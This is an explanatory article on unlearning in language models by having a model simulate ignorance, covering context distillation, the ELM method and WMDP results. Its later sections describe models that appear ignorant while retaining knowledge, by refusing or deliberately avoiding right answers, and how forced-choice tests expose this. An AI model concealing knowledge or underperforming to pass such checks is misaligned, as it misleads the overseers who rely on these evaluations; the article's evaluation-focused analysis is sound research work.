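# How reliably a language model can simulate its own ignorance for training

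## Why a model is asked to play ignorant

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, some chosen knowledge. Developers of large language models may want this because a court or privacy law requires them to remove copyrighted or personal material, or because the model has learned things from the web that could help someone build a weapon. In one family of unlearning methods, the developer instructs a copy of the model to answer as a novice or as if it had never learned the subject, then trains the model to imitate that behavior without the instruction.

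To train a model towards not knowing something, a developer needs examples of what not knowing looks like. Good examples are hard to find, so the developer asks a model to play ignorant.

### What there is to forget

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write, it draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) shows part of one such distribution for Meta's Llama-2-7B. After the words "Harry Potter studies", the model gave "magic" a probability of 0.22, "at" 0.17 and "the" 0.09. Its knowledge of the books consists of that 0.22 and similar shifts in the probabilities of many other words in other contexts, so there is no sentence about wizards inside the model that an engineer could find and delete.

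Training sets the probabilities. In pretraining, the first phase, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (about seven billion numbers in Llama-2-7B) so that the words that follow in the training text become more probable. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on a much smaller set of text, and it takes far less computation. Eldan and Russinovich put the pretraining of Llama-2-7B at over 184,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) and their own fine-tuning at about one.

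Unlearning by fine-tuning usually works with two collections of text. The forget set holds the examples whose knowledge should go, here passages from the Harry Potter novels or questions about them. The retain set holds examples on which the model's behaviour should stay the same, such as encyclopedia articles on other subjects. Most methods, according to the survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, look for weights $\theta$ that make a weighted sum small:

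$$J(\theta) = \lambda_f L_f(\theta) + \lambda_r L_r(\theta)$$

Here $L_f$ is a removal loss on the forget set, $L_r$ penalises damage on the retain set, and the two $\lambda$s set the balance between them. Some methods also penalise moving far from the original weights. $L_f$ is the hardest term to choose.

Eldan and Russinovich explain why it works badly to run pretraining backwards, penalising the model each time it correctly predicts the next word of the novels. If Harry walks up to someone and says "Hello. My name is", the next word is "Harry", and penalising it damages the model's ability to predict how people introduce themselves. After "Harry Potter's two best friends are", it takes many steps of this training to make "Ron" less likely, and the model then favours "Hermione". The model therefore needs something else to predict. For every word in the books, the developer has to estimate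 what a model that had never trained on them would have predicted. This estimate is the ignorance target, the distribution over next words that training pushes the model to match on the forget set.

### Three possible teachers

Distillation gets the target from a model. A teacher reads the text and outputs its probabilities, and training adjusts a student until the student's probabilities agree. The usual measure of disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a teacher distribution $p$ and a student distribution $q$ is

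$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_w p(w)\,\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

with the sum running over every word $w$ in the vocabulary. Suppose the teacher gives "the" a probability of 0.57 after "Harry Potter studies" and the student still gives it 0.09. That word adds $0.57 \times \log(0.57/0.09)$, about 1.05, to the total. A word with zero probability under the teacher adds nothing by itself. If "magic" is such a word, the student loses it only because probabilities must sum to one and the other words have to go up.

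The ideal teacher is a model retrained from scratch on everything except the books, because it is truly ignorant of them. Xu and colleagues define exact unlearning by comparison with such a model. Over the randomness of training, the unlearned weights must have the same distribution as the retrained ones, and agreement on a finite list of prompts is not enough. For Llama-2-7B, retraining would take roughly another 184,000 GPU-hours for each request to forget something, and the retrained model would already be the finished product, with no student left to train. The developer would also have to find all the text to leave out. Ron and Hermione appear in reviews, quizzes and fan fiction as well as in the novels, and Xu and colleagues warn that a convenient forget set can omit records that contributed to the knowledge. Retrained models are therefore used mainly for comparison in small experiments.

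A less expensive option is a separate, weaker model, such as a small one whose training text happened to contain little about the books. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) note in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* that it is common to use an auxiliary model to specify the behaviour a target model should mimic. But Eldan and Russinovich point out that predicting most words, even in a Harry Potter novel, requires a command of the language and no knowledge of Hogwarts. A weak teacher will be worse at predicting those words too, and the student would probably copy its clumsy English along with its ignorance. The two models also need a shared vocabulary so that their probabilities can be compared word for word. And an otherwise competent model without knowledge of such famous books may not exist.

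The remaining option is to use the model itself, with its weights frozen, and place an instruction before the text. This prompted teacher simulates ignorance, meaning that it still has the knowledge but acts as if it did not. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024), in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, tested the instruction alone, without changing any weights. Before each of 300 questions about Harry Potter, they told the model to answer "as if you never knew about it" and not to tell anyone that it had unlearned anything. GPT-4 then graded each answer from 0 to 5 for familiarity with the books. The instruction halved Llama-2-7B's score. Twenty steps of Eldan and Russinovich's fine-tuning lowered the same model's score further, but the larger Llama-2-13B scored lower still with only the instruction. GPT-4 with the instruction scored lower than every Llama model, including the fine-tuned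 ones, but it did so by declining to answer, which is different from not knowing.

Thaker and colleagues suggested that developers could use such answers as training data. This would avoid much of the work Eldan and Russinovich had done to construct their targets without a suitable teacher. They had trained a second model to know the Harry Potter novels even better, to see which words it favoured, and had used GPT-4 to compile a dictionary of about 1,500 names and phrases with generic substitutes ("Skyball" for Quidditch). Even so, their model kept much of its knowledge. Gandikota and colleagues found that after this treatment, the chat version of Llama-2-7B fell only from 66.4% to 58.6% on a four-option Harry Potter quiz, where guessing would give 25%.

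A prompted teacher requires only a one-sentence instruction and an extra pass through the model. Because the teacher and student start as the same model, they share a vocabulary and, in principle, the same full command of English. The method also requires little data. In *DUET*, Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2026) gave the teacher an instruction much like the one above and used 100 questions about the novels, without answers, as their forget set. They trained the student to match the teacher's raw scores for its top few candidates for the first word of the reply, rather than its whole distribution. Training is still worthwhile because anyone who removes or overrides an instruction gets the original model back.

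Telling a model to play ignorant can also harm its answers to unrelated questions. In experiments by Thaker and colleagues, the Harry Potter instruction cut the accuracy of Llama-2-7B's chat version from 0.577 to 0.189 on HellaSwag, a common-sense test unrelated to the novels. On a different benchmark, about fictional authors whom the model had learned about through fine-tuning, a one-line instruction did not change the answers at all. Zhong and colleagues assume that the instruction barely affects unrelated questions, and they also use it on the retain set. If it damaged a teacher's performance as it did on HellaSwag, a student trained this way would presumably inherit the damage. Gandikota and colleagues, whose target contrasts a novice prompt with an expert one, avoid that risk by matching the original model without any instruction on the retain set.

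### From context distillation to acted ignorance

Training a prompt into a model's weights is an older idea than using it to forget. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, called it context distillation. They had a prompt of about 4,600 words, made up of fourteen invented conversations, that turned a plain language model into a polite and helpful assistant. It took up room in the model's limited input and cost computation at every use. They wanted the same behaviour without it, so they fine-tuned with the loss

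$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

where $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is text from a large corpus, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ is the student. The teacher has the prompt in front of it and the student does not.

Context distillation aims to make a model behave as it would with the prompt in its context, which is different from fine-tuning it on the prompt's text. Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference with counting. A model prompted with the numbers 1 to 63 will predict 64 next. Fine-tuning the model on that list will not make it predict 64 unprompted, although it will continue the pattern once a list has begun.

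People who chatted with both versions preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time, which the researchers treated as weak evidence that distillation lost something. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, extended the method to task instructions and worked examples, and found that a model could internalise both. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports further gains from training the student on its own text instead of the teacher's. With Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, accuracy was 77.6% with the context supplied in the prompt, 78.5% after ordinary context distillation and 79.7% with the newer version. The technique therefore works fairly well for moving a prompt's effect into the weights.

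Asking a model to be ignorant is odder than asking it to be polite. To be polite, the model can draw on what it has learned about politeness, and a reader can tell from the answer whether it succeeded. But to simulate ignorance of Harry Potter, it must work out what it would predict if its weights were different, using only its actual weights. Those are the same weights that make "magic" likely after "Harry Potter studies".

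Simulated ignorance may differ from true ignorance. The prompted teacher might decline to answer where an ignorant model would guess. It might avoid "magic" so carefully that the avoidance is itself a clue, or it might give "magic" slightly more probability than a model never trained on the books would. Any such effect of the supposedly missing knowledge on the output is leakage, whether or not the model states the fact.

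The other question is what a student model learns when its teacher simulates ignorance imperfectly. A student that matched its teacher perfectly would also reproduce any probability the teacher wrongly places on answers it is supposed not to know. Real students match imperfectly and train on limited data, so these errors might shrink or grow. Most of the available experiments test only the teacher, by prompting a model to act ignorant and examining its output, without training a student. Any conclusion about a trained student drawn from these results is therefore an inference.

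### A test with a known guessing rate

The Harry Potter books are a harmless example, but much of the work on acted ignorance concerns weapons-related knowledge and reports its results on one test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes this set of four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. A public list of dangerous facts would itself be a hazard, so specialists wrote proxy questions about knowledge that leads to dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms part of it. As a check, Li and colleagues held back 122 biosecurity questions that looked too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public biosecurity questions, both before and after unlearning.

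WMDP has 4,157 questions in the original paper, but later work uses 3,668, which *ICCU* (2026) breaks down into 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. In the standard procedure, software compares the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D and takes the most probable letter as its answer, so the model cannot refuse to choose. Random guessing gives 25% on average. On the biology part, chance typically moves a guesser's score by little more than one percentage point, so a result far from 25% in either direction needs another explanation.

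Before any unlearning, the model Zephyr-7B scored 65.5% on biology and 42.9% on cybersecurity, and the larger Yi-34B scored 76.3% and 45.8%. Li and colleagues read a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge a malicious user would need. They are more cautious about high scores, since a model may know the separate facts but be unable to combine them into a working plan. Developers usually report accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, alongside the WMDP score to show that the model has not simply become worse at everything.

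WMDP comes with a forget set, a collection of biology papers and cybersecurity documents, but a model retrained without these documents could well score above 25% on the WMDP questions. *SHRED* (2026) reports that a longer keyword from the correct answer appears somewhere in the collection for only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. The figure for biology is 92.9%, though many of those matches are coincidental. Much of the knowledge WMDP tests must therefore come from other text. A student that an unlearning method had driven down to 25% could then show less knowledge than a model that had never seen the forget set.

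## How novice and expert prompts define a training target

Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), a method Gandikota and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, runs the frozen model on the same text under two instructions, one casting it as an expert in the subject and the other as a novice. The ignorance target comes from the difference between the two sets of predictions, so the student does not copy the prompted novice directly.

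### Reading a prompt as a label

A language model normally predicts the text that follows a prefix. Gandikota and colleagues instead use the model to estimate how likely it is that a particular prefix came before a given text. If the prefix is "The following text reflects no knowledge of bioweapons", a high probability means that the text seems to be written by someone without that knowledge. The model thus acts as a classifier that sorts text by what its writer seems to know, with the prefix as a class label.

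The model needs no extra training for this, because Bayes' rule turns the classification back into ordinary prediction. Let $x$ be the text, $c_+$ the novice prefix and $c_-$ the expert prefix. For either prefix,

$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid c)\,P(c)}{P(x)}$$

and dividing the novice version by the expert version gives

$$\frac{P(c_+ \mid x)}{P(c_- \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid c_+)}{P(x \mid c_-)} \cdot \frac{P(c_+)}{P(c_-)}$$

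The last fraction compares how common the two prefixes are in general. It is the same for every text, so it disappears in the final step, which rescales the probabilities to sum to one. ELM multiplies the original model's probability by the remaining ratio, raised to a power $\eta$ (eta) that sets the strength of the erasure:

$$P_{\text{erased}}(x) \propto P(x)\left(\frac{P(x \mid c_+)}{P(x \mid c_-)}\right)^{\eta}$$

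During training, $x$ is the next word at some point in a forget-set passage. The frozen model predicts that word once from the plain passage, once with the expert prefix added, and once with the novice prefix added. The student sees only the plain passage. The ratio at that point measures how far this word should shift a reader's odds that the writer is a novice.

With $\eta = 0$ the target is the original model. If $c_-$ were an empty prefix and $\eta$ were 1, $P(x)$ would cancel and leave $P(x \mid c_+)$, the ordinary prompted teacher of context distillation. ELM therefore adds an expert prefix and the exponent $\eta$ to that method. A prefix that mentions bioweapons makes words about bioweapons more likely, even when it describes a novice. The expert prefix mentions the same subject, so dividing by the probabilities the model assigns under it should cancel much of that effect.

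### What the exponent does

Suppose only three words could come next: the right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know", which is counted here as one word. The probabilities in the first three rows are invented.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prefix | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Expert prefix | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Novice prefix | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Novice divided by expert | 0.64 | 1.25 | 3.00 |
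| Target with $\eta = 1$ | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Target with $\eta = 5$ | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

This novice is not very convincing, since it still gives the right answer 45% of the time. For $\eta = 1$, multiplying the first row by the ratios gives 0.386, 0.313 and 0.450. Dividing each by their sum, 1.148, gives the target. The right answer's probability in the target is already below the novice's 0.45, and with $\eta = 5$ it is close to zero.

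Gandikota and colleagues tried a range of exponents, found that low ones had little effect, and settled on $\eta = 500$. If the exponent acts exactly as they write it in the formula, it makes very small differences between the prompts enormous. A word with a ratio of 1.02 gains a factor of $1.02^{500}$, or about 20,000, over a word with a ratio of 1.00. The original probabilities then hardly affect the target. For example, if the original model gives one word a probability of one half and another a probability of one in a million, but the unlikely word's ratio is 3% higher, the unlikely word gets more than 80% of the target probability.

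At this strength the target puts nearly all its probability on a single word, the one whose probability the novice prompt raises most relative to the expert prompt. How ignorant the novice is in absolute terms makes almost no difference. If the novice in the example simulated ignorance much less well, with probabilities of 0.69, 0.205 and 0.105, it would give the right answer nearly as often as the expert does, but with $\eta = 500$ the target would still put over 99.99% on "I don't know". Knowledge that shows equally under both prompts cancels out, so ELM can get a strong target from a poor simulation of ignorance.

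ELM's target can turn a small error in the wrong direction into a total one. For example, the right answer might be an everyday word, and the expert prompt might shift a little probability from it to a technical synonym. The everyday word might then get 0.61 under the novice prompt and 0.60 under the expert prompt. If "I don't know" stays at 0.15 under both prompts and the wrong answer gets 0.24 under the novice and 0.25 under the expert, the target puts over 99.9% on the right answer. An error of one percentage point would barely affect a student trained to copy the novice directly, but ELM's student would learn to give the right answer with near certainty.

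The exponent also discards any information about how unsure a novice would be. A model that had never learned a fact would usually spread its guesses over several answers. ELM's target is close to certain wherever the two prompts differ noticeably, and it may rule out the right answer far more firmly than the wrong one. If "I don't know" were removed from the example, leaving only the other two words, the original model would choose the right one 71% of the time and the novice 64%. The target would choose it 55% of the time with $\eta = 1$ and only 8% with $\eta = 5$, compared with 50% for random guessing. Choosing the right answer less often than chance is inverted knowledge, because a model must be able to tell which answer is right to avoid it so reliably.

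A student may not learn this. When "I don't know" has almost all the probability in the target, training mostly raises the probability of that response, and it makes no practical difference whether the target for the right answer is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-100}$. The student may therefore give both answers low probability without strongly preferring either.

### Training the student

The erase loss compares the student with this target on passages from the forget set:

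$$L_{\text{erase}} = \mathbb{E}_{X \in D_{\text{erase}}}\, CE\big(P_{\theta^*}(X),\, P_{\text{erased}}(X)\big)$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the student's weights and $CE$ is cross-entropy, which for a target $p$ and a student $q$ is $-\sum_w p(w)\log q(w)$. Cross-entropy differs from the Kullback–Leibler divergence only by a term that depends only on the target, so the same student minimises both. When the target puts all its probability on one word, cross-entropy reduces to minus the logarithm of the student's probability for that word. Training on ELM's target with $\eta = 500$ is then much like ordinary fine-tuning on text in which a rule chose each next word.

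For biology, Gandikota and colleagues took 5,000 passages of at most 700 characters from the forget set that comes with WMDP, and for cybersecurity they took 1,000. On the retain set, the student has to match the original model without any prefix:

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{X \in D_{\text{retain}}}\, CE\big(P_{\theta^*}(X),\, P_{\theta}(X)\big)$$

On small models these two losses lead to gibberish whenever the subject comes up, so ELM adds a third. The original model writes a continuation to a prompt $X_p$ from the forget set, with the same reweighting applied at each word. The student then trains on that continuation:

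$$L_{\text{fluency}} = \mathbb{E}_{X_p \in D_{\text{erase}}} \sum_{t=2}^{T} CE\big(P_{\theta^*}(x_t \mid X_p, x_{1:t-1}),\, P_{\text{erased}}(x_t \mid X_p, x_{1:t-1})\big)$$

The sum covers only the $T$ generated words, so the student is not trained to produce the dangerous text in the prompt. The full objective is a weighted sum of all three losses.

The fluency training conflicts with the aim of simulating ignorance. Gandikota and colleagues say on their project page that an edited model should act as if it had never heard of the concept. But before the original model writes its continuation, they insert a stock sentence that calls the concept harmful and proposes a more cheerful topic. They intend the edited model to acknowledge the subject and steer away from it, and they note that a developer could choose another behaviour by changing the sentence. Asked about two families of viruses,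 the edited model answers that "alphaviruses are alpha dominant" and then calls the matter "too dangerous to pursue", although a model that had never encountered the subject would have no basis for calling it dangerous.

ELM also restricts which weights can change. It uses low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weight matrix $W_0$ and adds a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. For Zephyr-7B, Gandikota and colleagues used rank-4 corrections in layers 4 to 7 because they found that editing early layers removed more knowledge than editing late ones. Training those layers without the rank limit lowered the biology score further, to 25.4%, but it also lowered MMLU to 45.2%, compared with 56.6% with the limit. Some of ELM's precision therefore comes from the rank limit rather than the training target.

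### How much the scores fell

The table gives Gandikota and colleagues' results before and after ELM. The first three columns of figures are percentages of correct answers. Reverse perplexity measures how unpredictable the edited model's replies to WMDP questions, of up to 500 tokens, are to a separate model, Llama-3.1-8B. Lower values are supposed to mean more fluent writing.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | Reverse perplexity |
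|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 64.4 → 29.7 | 44.3 → 27.2 | 58.5 → 56.6 | 6.0 → 10.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.6 → 28.7 | 44.3 → 26.4 | 59.7 → 55.4 | 10.5 → 15.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 71.2 → 33.3 | 45.3 → 26.6 | 62.1 → 57.2 | 9.1 → 4.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 71.3 → 32.2 | 46.7 → 27.2 | 63.7 → 61.6 | 3.6 → 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7 → 33.1 | 61.8 → 27.1 | 80.8 → 78.4 | 3.2 → 4.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 82.4 → 33.7 | 54.8 → 28.2 | 77.7 → 75.2 | 2.8 → 4.8 |

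These are large drops, with only a modest loss of general knowledge. The cybersecurity scores end close to the 25% expected from guessing. The biology scores stay four to nine points above that, which is too large a gap to be luck on a test of this size. Some biology knowledge may have survived, but a competent reader without it could also beat 25% by ruling out implausible options.

None of the six models shows inverted knowledge on this test, although the formula could easily produce it. One reason may be that ELM trains on passages from papers, while WMDP is a multiple-choice test with answers A to D. The training targets for words in a biology paper don't directly specify which letter the student should choose, so a low WMDP score depends on the student generalising from one format to the other.

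Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published with WMDP, can reach almost the same scores as ELM without using prompts or roles. It pushes the model's internal activations towards a random direction whenever the model processes text from the forget set. With RMU, Zephyr-7B scored 30.5% on biology, 27.3% on cybersecurity and 57.5% on MMLU. Its text was much less fluent than with ELM, with a reverse perplexity of 24.8 against 10.9.

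RMU did much worse than ELM on the other small models. On Mistral-7B, for example, it lowered the model's MMLU score to 27.1%. But Gandikota and colleagues chose RMU's settings for those models themselves, and they give two different biology scores for RMU on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 66.8% in one table and 46.2% in another. The comparison on Zephyr is probably fairer, because there they used the model released by RMU's developers.

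### Whether the novice matters

Gandikota and colleagues tested what each part of ELM contributes by removing the losses one at a time on Zephyr-7B. They also tried replacing the erase target with random numbers, and in one version they replaced the fluency text with unrelated Wikipedia passages as well.

| Version of ELM | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU | Reverse perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
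| Complete | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 11.0 |
| Without erase loss | 64.8 | 42.7 | 58.0 | 2.7 |
| Without retain loss | 24.3 | 25.8 | 23.6 | 22.0 |
| Without fluency loss | 27.6 | 26.4 | 55.7 | 29.8 |
| Random erase target | 57.9 | 28.7 | 57.8 | 10.9 |
| Random target and random fluency text | 51.3 | 30.6 | 58.4 | 9.5 |

With random targets, the biology score stayed at 57.9%, far above the score with the real target, so the contrast between the prompts must carry information about biology. In cybersecurity, the random target lowered the score almost as much as the real one, to 28.7% against 27.2%, so ELM's low score there is poor evidence that the model can act as a novice. The fluency training cannot explain the random target's effect, because without the erase loss the score stayed at 42.7%. Zephyr knew less about cybersecurity to begin with, and perhaps what it knew was easier to disrupt.

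The last row also casts doubt on reverse perplexity as a measure of fluency. Gandikota and colleagues show a sample from this version that repeats "crefactor" with numbers in between. Repetitive text soon becomes easy to predict, and this version scored better on average than complete ELM.

Even for biology, the random target does not show how much the novice prompt contributes, because it removes the expert prompt, the novice prompt and the exponent together. Gandikota and colleagues describe $c_+$ as optional, and their examples include both "novice in bioweapons" and "expert in biology", so $c_+$ need not describe someone ignorant. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026), which describes ELM as a related method, likewise calls $c_+$ a prompt for an alternative concept and does not require a novice. ELM may work mainly by moving the student away from the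 expert. A more informative experiment would keep the expert prefix and the exponent but replace the novice prefix with an empty or irrelevant one. If the scores stayed the same, the model's ability to play a novice would matter little to the method.

### What has to be true of the two prompts

The argument for the novice prefix assumes that it shifts the model's predictions toward what a novice would write. A small shift can be enough because the exponent is large. If the novice and expert prompts give exactly the same predictions, every ratio is 1 and the target is the original model, whatever the value of $\eta$. Otherwise, the exponent amplifies the difference. Thaker and colleagues found that a one-line instruction did not change a model's answers about fictional authors, but it may still have shifted the underlying probabilities slightly, and ELM could use those shifts.

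Even a faint idea of a novice can be the wrong training target. Models learn about novices from human writing, in which people who call themselves novices tend to ask questions, apologise and make typical beginners' mistakes. A model that had never read any virology would behave differently. Partway through a virology paper, it would probably continue in the style of a paper but put something vague or wrong where the technical term should be. ELM pushes the student towards behaving like a self-described novice, and one of its sample answers even includes speculation about what a "novice writer" knows.

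A prefix must also keep its influence well into the passage. Experts wrote most of the forget set, so the passage soon contradicts the claim that its author is a novice. Suppose the model treats the prefix as evidence about the author, and the novice prefix makes an expert author 100 times less likely than a novice one. Suppose also that each word of the passage favours an expert by a factor of 1.1. The odds are about even by the 49th word. After 100 words, or about 700 characters, they are nearly 140 to 1 in favour of an expert, and the model's predictions are almost the same under the novice and expert prefixes.

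This may be part of why ELM needs such a high exponent. If, in the same example, an expert would give the right answer a probability of 0.7 and a novice 0.1, then after 100 words the model with the novice prefix gives it about 0.696, so the ratio is 0.994. Raising that ratio to the power 500 still cuts the right answer's probability by a factor of about 20 relative to a word on which the two prefixes agree.

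Models trained to follow instructions may stay in a role for longer than this calculation suggests, because they have learned to treat the prompt as an instruction and not just as evidence about the author. Measuring the ratio word by word along the passages would show how quickly it approaches 1. The ablations establish only that enough of the biology signal survives somewhere in the passages to lower the quiz score.

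The two prompts should differ on words that carry knowledge and agree on all the others, which is the hardest condition to meet. A good ignorance target would leave unchanged the words that need only a command of the language. ELM's target can do so only if the two prompts agree almost perfectly on those words. With $\eta = 500$, a difference of 0.14% between the ratios of two words doubles the odds of one against the other. The "expert" and "novice" prompts surely differ enough in tone, sentence length and the choice between plain and technical words to shift the ratios by more than that. The exponent then amplifies these differences of style along with the differences of knowledge.

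The results fit this explanation. Without the fluency loss, Zephyr's reverse perplexity rose to 29.8 and the model wrote gibberish about the erased subject, as one would expect if the target were wrong for ordinary words too. Gandikota and colleagues report that even models trained with the complete ELM method sometimes write incoherent text, and suggest that the method changes the probabilities too aggressively. The fluency loss also weakened the erasure. Llama-3-8B scored 28% on biology without the fluency loss and 37% with its standard weight.

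### Larger models without the fluency loss

Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3-70B did not need the fluency loss. Without it, Qwen's reverse perplexity was 5.1 instead of 4.8, and Llama's was 4.3, slightly better than with the loss. The biology scores were also a little lower, at 32.7% and 32.1%. Gandikota and colleagues infer that larger models classify text more precisely by the knowledge it reflects, and that their targets therefore damage ordinary language less.

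This could be true, and it would matter for every method that relies on a model simulating ignorance, because the simulation would improve with size. But the evidence is indirect. Larger models already write more fluently and may recover better from a bad target. The edit may also be smaller relative to the model. Zephyr has 32 layers and Llama-3-70B has 80, so if the edit covers four layers in both, it changes an eighth of Zephyr's layers and a twentieth of Llama-3-70B's. The fluency score comes from Llama-3.1-8B, which is closely related to Llama-3-70B and may therefore assign higher probability to its text. And the "crefactor" text shows that reverse perplexity does not reliably indicate whether text makes sense.

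A better test would collect passages on the same topics by people whose level of knowledge is known, then check how well each model's novice-to-expert ratio distinguishes novices' passages from experts'. If larger models did better on passages matched for style, that would support the inference. The scores after unlearning do not support it, since the two large models ended at about 33% on biology and Zephyr at 29.7%, although the large models started higher and dropped further.

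### Damage to neighbouring subjects

Gandikota and colleagues admit that ELM harms knowledge close to what it erases. Both ELM and RMU slightly lowered accuracy on the MMLU subjects most closely related to biosecurity and cybersecurity. The overall MMLU score partly hides this drop because it averages over 57 subjects, most of them unrelated to viruses or computers. The researchers regard deeply interconnected concepts as the most serious difficulty, since changing how a model handles one can affect many others.

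The choice of prompts probably contributes to the damage. An expert in bioweapons knows much ordinary biology and a novice in bioweapons may know none, so the difference between them includes harmless facts about cells and vaccines. The forget set doesn't separate harmless knowledge from dangerous knowledge, because its biology papers contain both. Using "expert in biology" for $c_+$ should narrow the difference, because both prompts would then favour ordinary biology and the ratio would isolate what only the weapons expert knows. The student would then learn to imitate a biologist who has never worked on weapons, which is closer to what a developer wants than a novice is.

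## Telling ignorance from refusal and deliberate error

When a developer tells a model to act as if it did not know a subject, the model can guess as an uninformed person would, decline to answer, or work out the right answer and deliberately avoid it. All three keep the right answer out of most replies, so a developer who checks only whether the right answer is missing cannot tell them apart.

Suppose the question is which sport Harry Potter plays on a broomstick. The last column of the table shows the expected results for 100 four-option questions in a forced-choice test, where the model must pick an option.

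| Behaviour | Reply to the open question | Forced-choice score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed guess | "Some kind of flying polo?" | About 25 |
| Refusal | "I'm not familiar with Harry Potter." | Anything up to the original model's score |
| Deliberate error | "Broomstick racing." | Well below 25 |

A wrong answer to an open question could be a guess or a deliberate error, and nothing in the reply shows which. A refusal is no more informative, because a model that knows about Quidditch can write the same refusal as one that doesn't. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, showed that a refusal can hide knowledge. They told Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads both images and text, to answer 120 questions about fictitious people with "I don't know", and it did so every time. When they made it choose a lettered answer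 instead, 43.3% of its choices were right, compared with 64.2% without the instruction.

### What a score of 10 out of 100 means

If a model guesses independently on each of $n$ questions and has a chance $p$ of being right each time, the probability of exactly $k$ right answers is

$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k}\,p^k\,(1-p)^{n-k}$$

Random guessing on $n = 100$ questions with four options each ($p = 1/4$) gives an expected score of $np = 25$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{np(1-p)} = \sqrt{18.75}$, or about 4.3. Most guessers score between 21 and 29. A score of 10 is about 3.5 standard deviations below the expected score, and only about one guesser in 7,300 would score 10 or lower. A model that scores 10 almost certainly has inverted knowledge, meaning that it uses some knowledge of the right answers to avoid them.

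Doctors use the same reasoning to catch patients who feign a disability. Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum (2020), in *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, calculated how low a score on a hearing test must be to suggest that the patient is deliberately giving wrong answers. That threshold depends heavily on the number of questions. With 20 four-option questions, a score of 0 or 1 is suspicious, but about 9% of guessers get 2 or fewer right, so a 10% success rate on a test this short proves little.

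The calculation can go wrong if the model's answers follow a pattern. A model that always picks A will score 10 if A is right in only 10 of the 100 questions. Shuffling the options for each question prevents this.

A score near 25 is much weaker evidence of ignorance than a score of 10 is of knowledge. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019), in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, note that many people who feign memory loss or sensory deficits answer at random on purpose, and the test misses them. A model could also score exactly 25 through a mixture of behaviours. It might know 60 of the 100 answers, give 15 of them and avoid the other 45, then guess on the remaining 40 questions and get 10 right.

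### Recovering an avoided answer

Someone who knows that a model avoids right answers can use this to guess better. If the model scores 10 out of 100, the right answer to each of the other 90 questions is one of the three options it did not choose. Guessing among those three options on every question gives an expected score of 30, five more than guessing without the model. Even if the model never chose the right answer, the expected score would be only 33.

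Fewer options make the leak much worse. In the two-answer example with ELM's formula and $\eta = 5$, the target was right 8% of the time, so picking the other answer would be right 92% of the time.

Asking the same question repeatedly also helps. Suppose the model always avoids the right answer and picks at random among the three wrong ones. After ten attempts, there is a 95% chance that it has chosen every wrong answer at least once, so the right answer is the only one it hasn't chosen. If the person can see the model's probabilities, asking once may be enough, because a model that avoids the right answer this way ranks it last. Chen and colleagues therefore require that an unlearned model rank the right answer neither consistently first nor consistently last. Their own model met this condition about as well as chance would predict. Pushing the score as far as possible below the chance score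 of 25 may thus make the knowledge easier to recover.

### Five criteria for a faithful simulation

A faithful simulation of ignorance should resemble a truly ignorant model on five criteria, each of which is easy to misapply: its overall score, which questions it misses, how its wrong answers are distributed, whether it also lacks related facts and inferences, and how stable all of these are when someone rewords the question.

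A model that knows no biology but is good at tests can score above 25% on four-option biology questions. The usual assumption, stated in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024), is that accuracy close to 25% indicates successful unlearning. According to *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), the longest option is correct in 42% of the WMDP biology questions, and some questions can be answered without being read. The small model gemma-2b-it answered 172 questions correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options, and still did so for 39 of them after the researchers removed the question text. The 29% to 34% that models scored on biology after unlearning with ELM is therefore compatible with complete ignorance. The score to aim for is the one that a model ignorant of biology would get on the same test.

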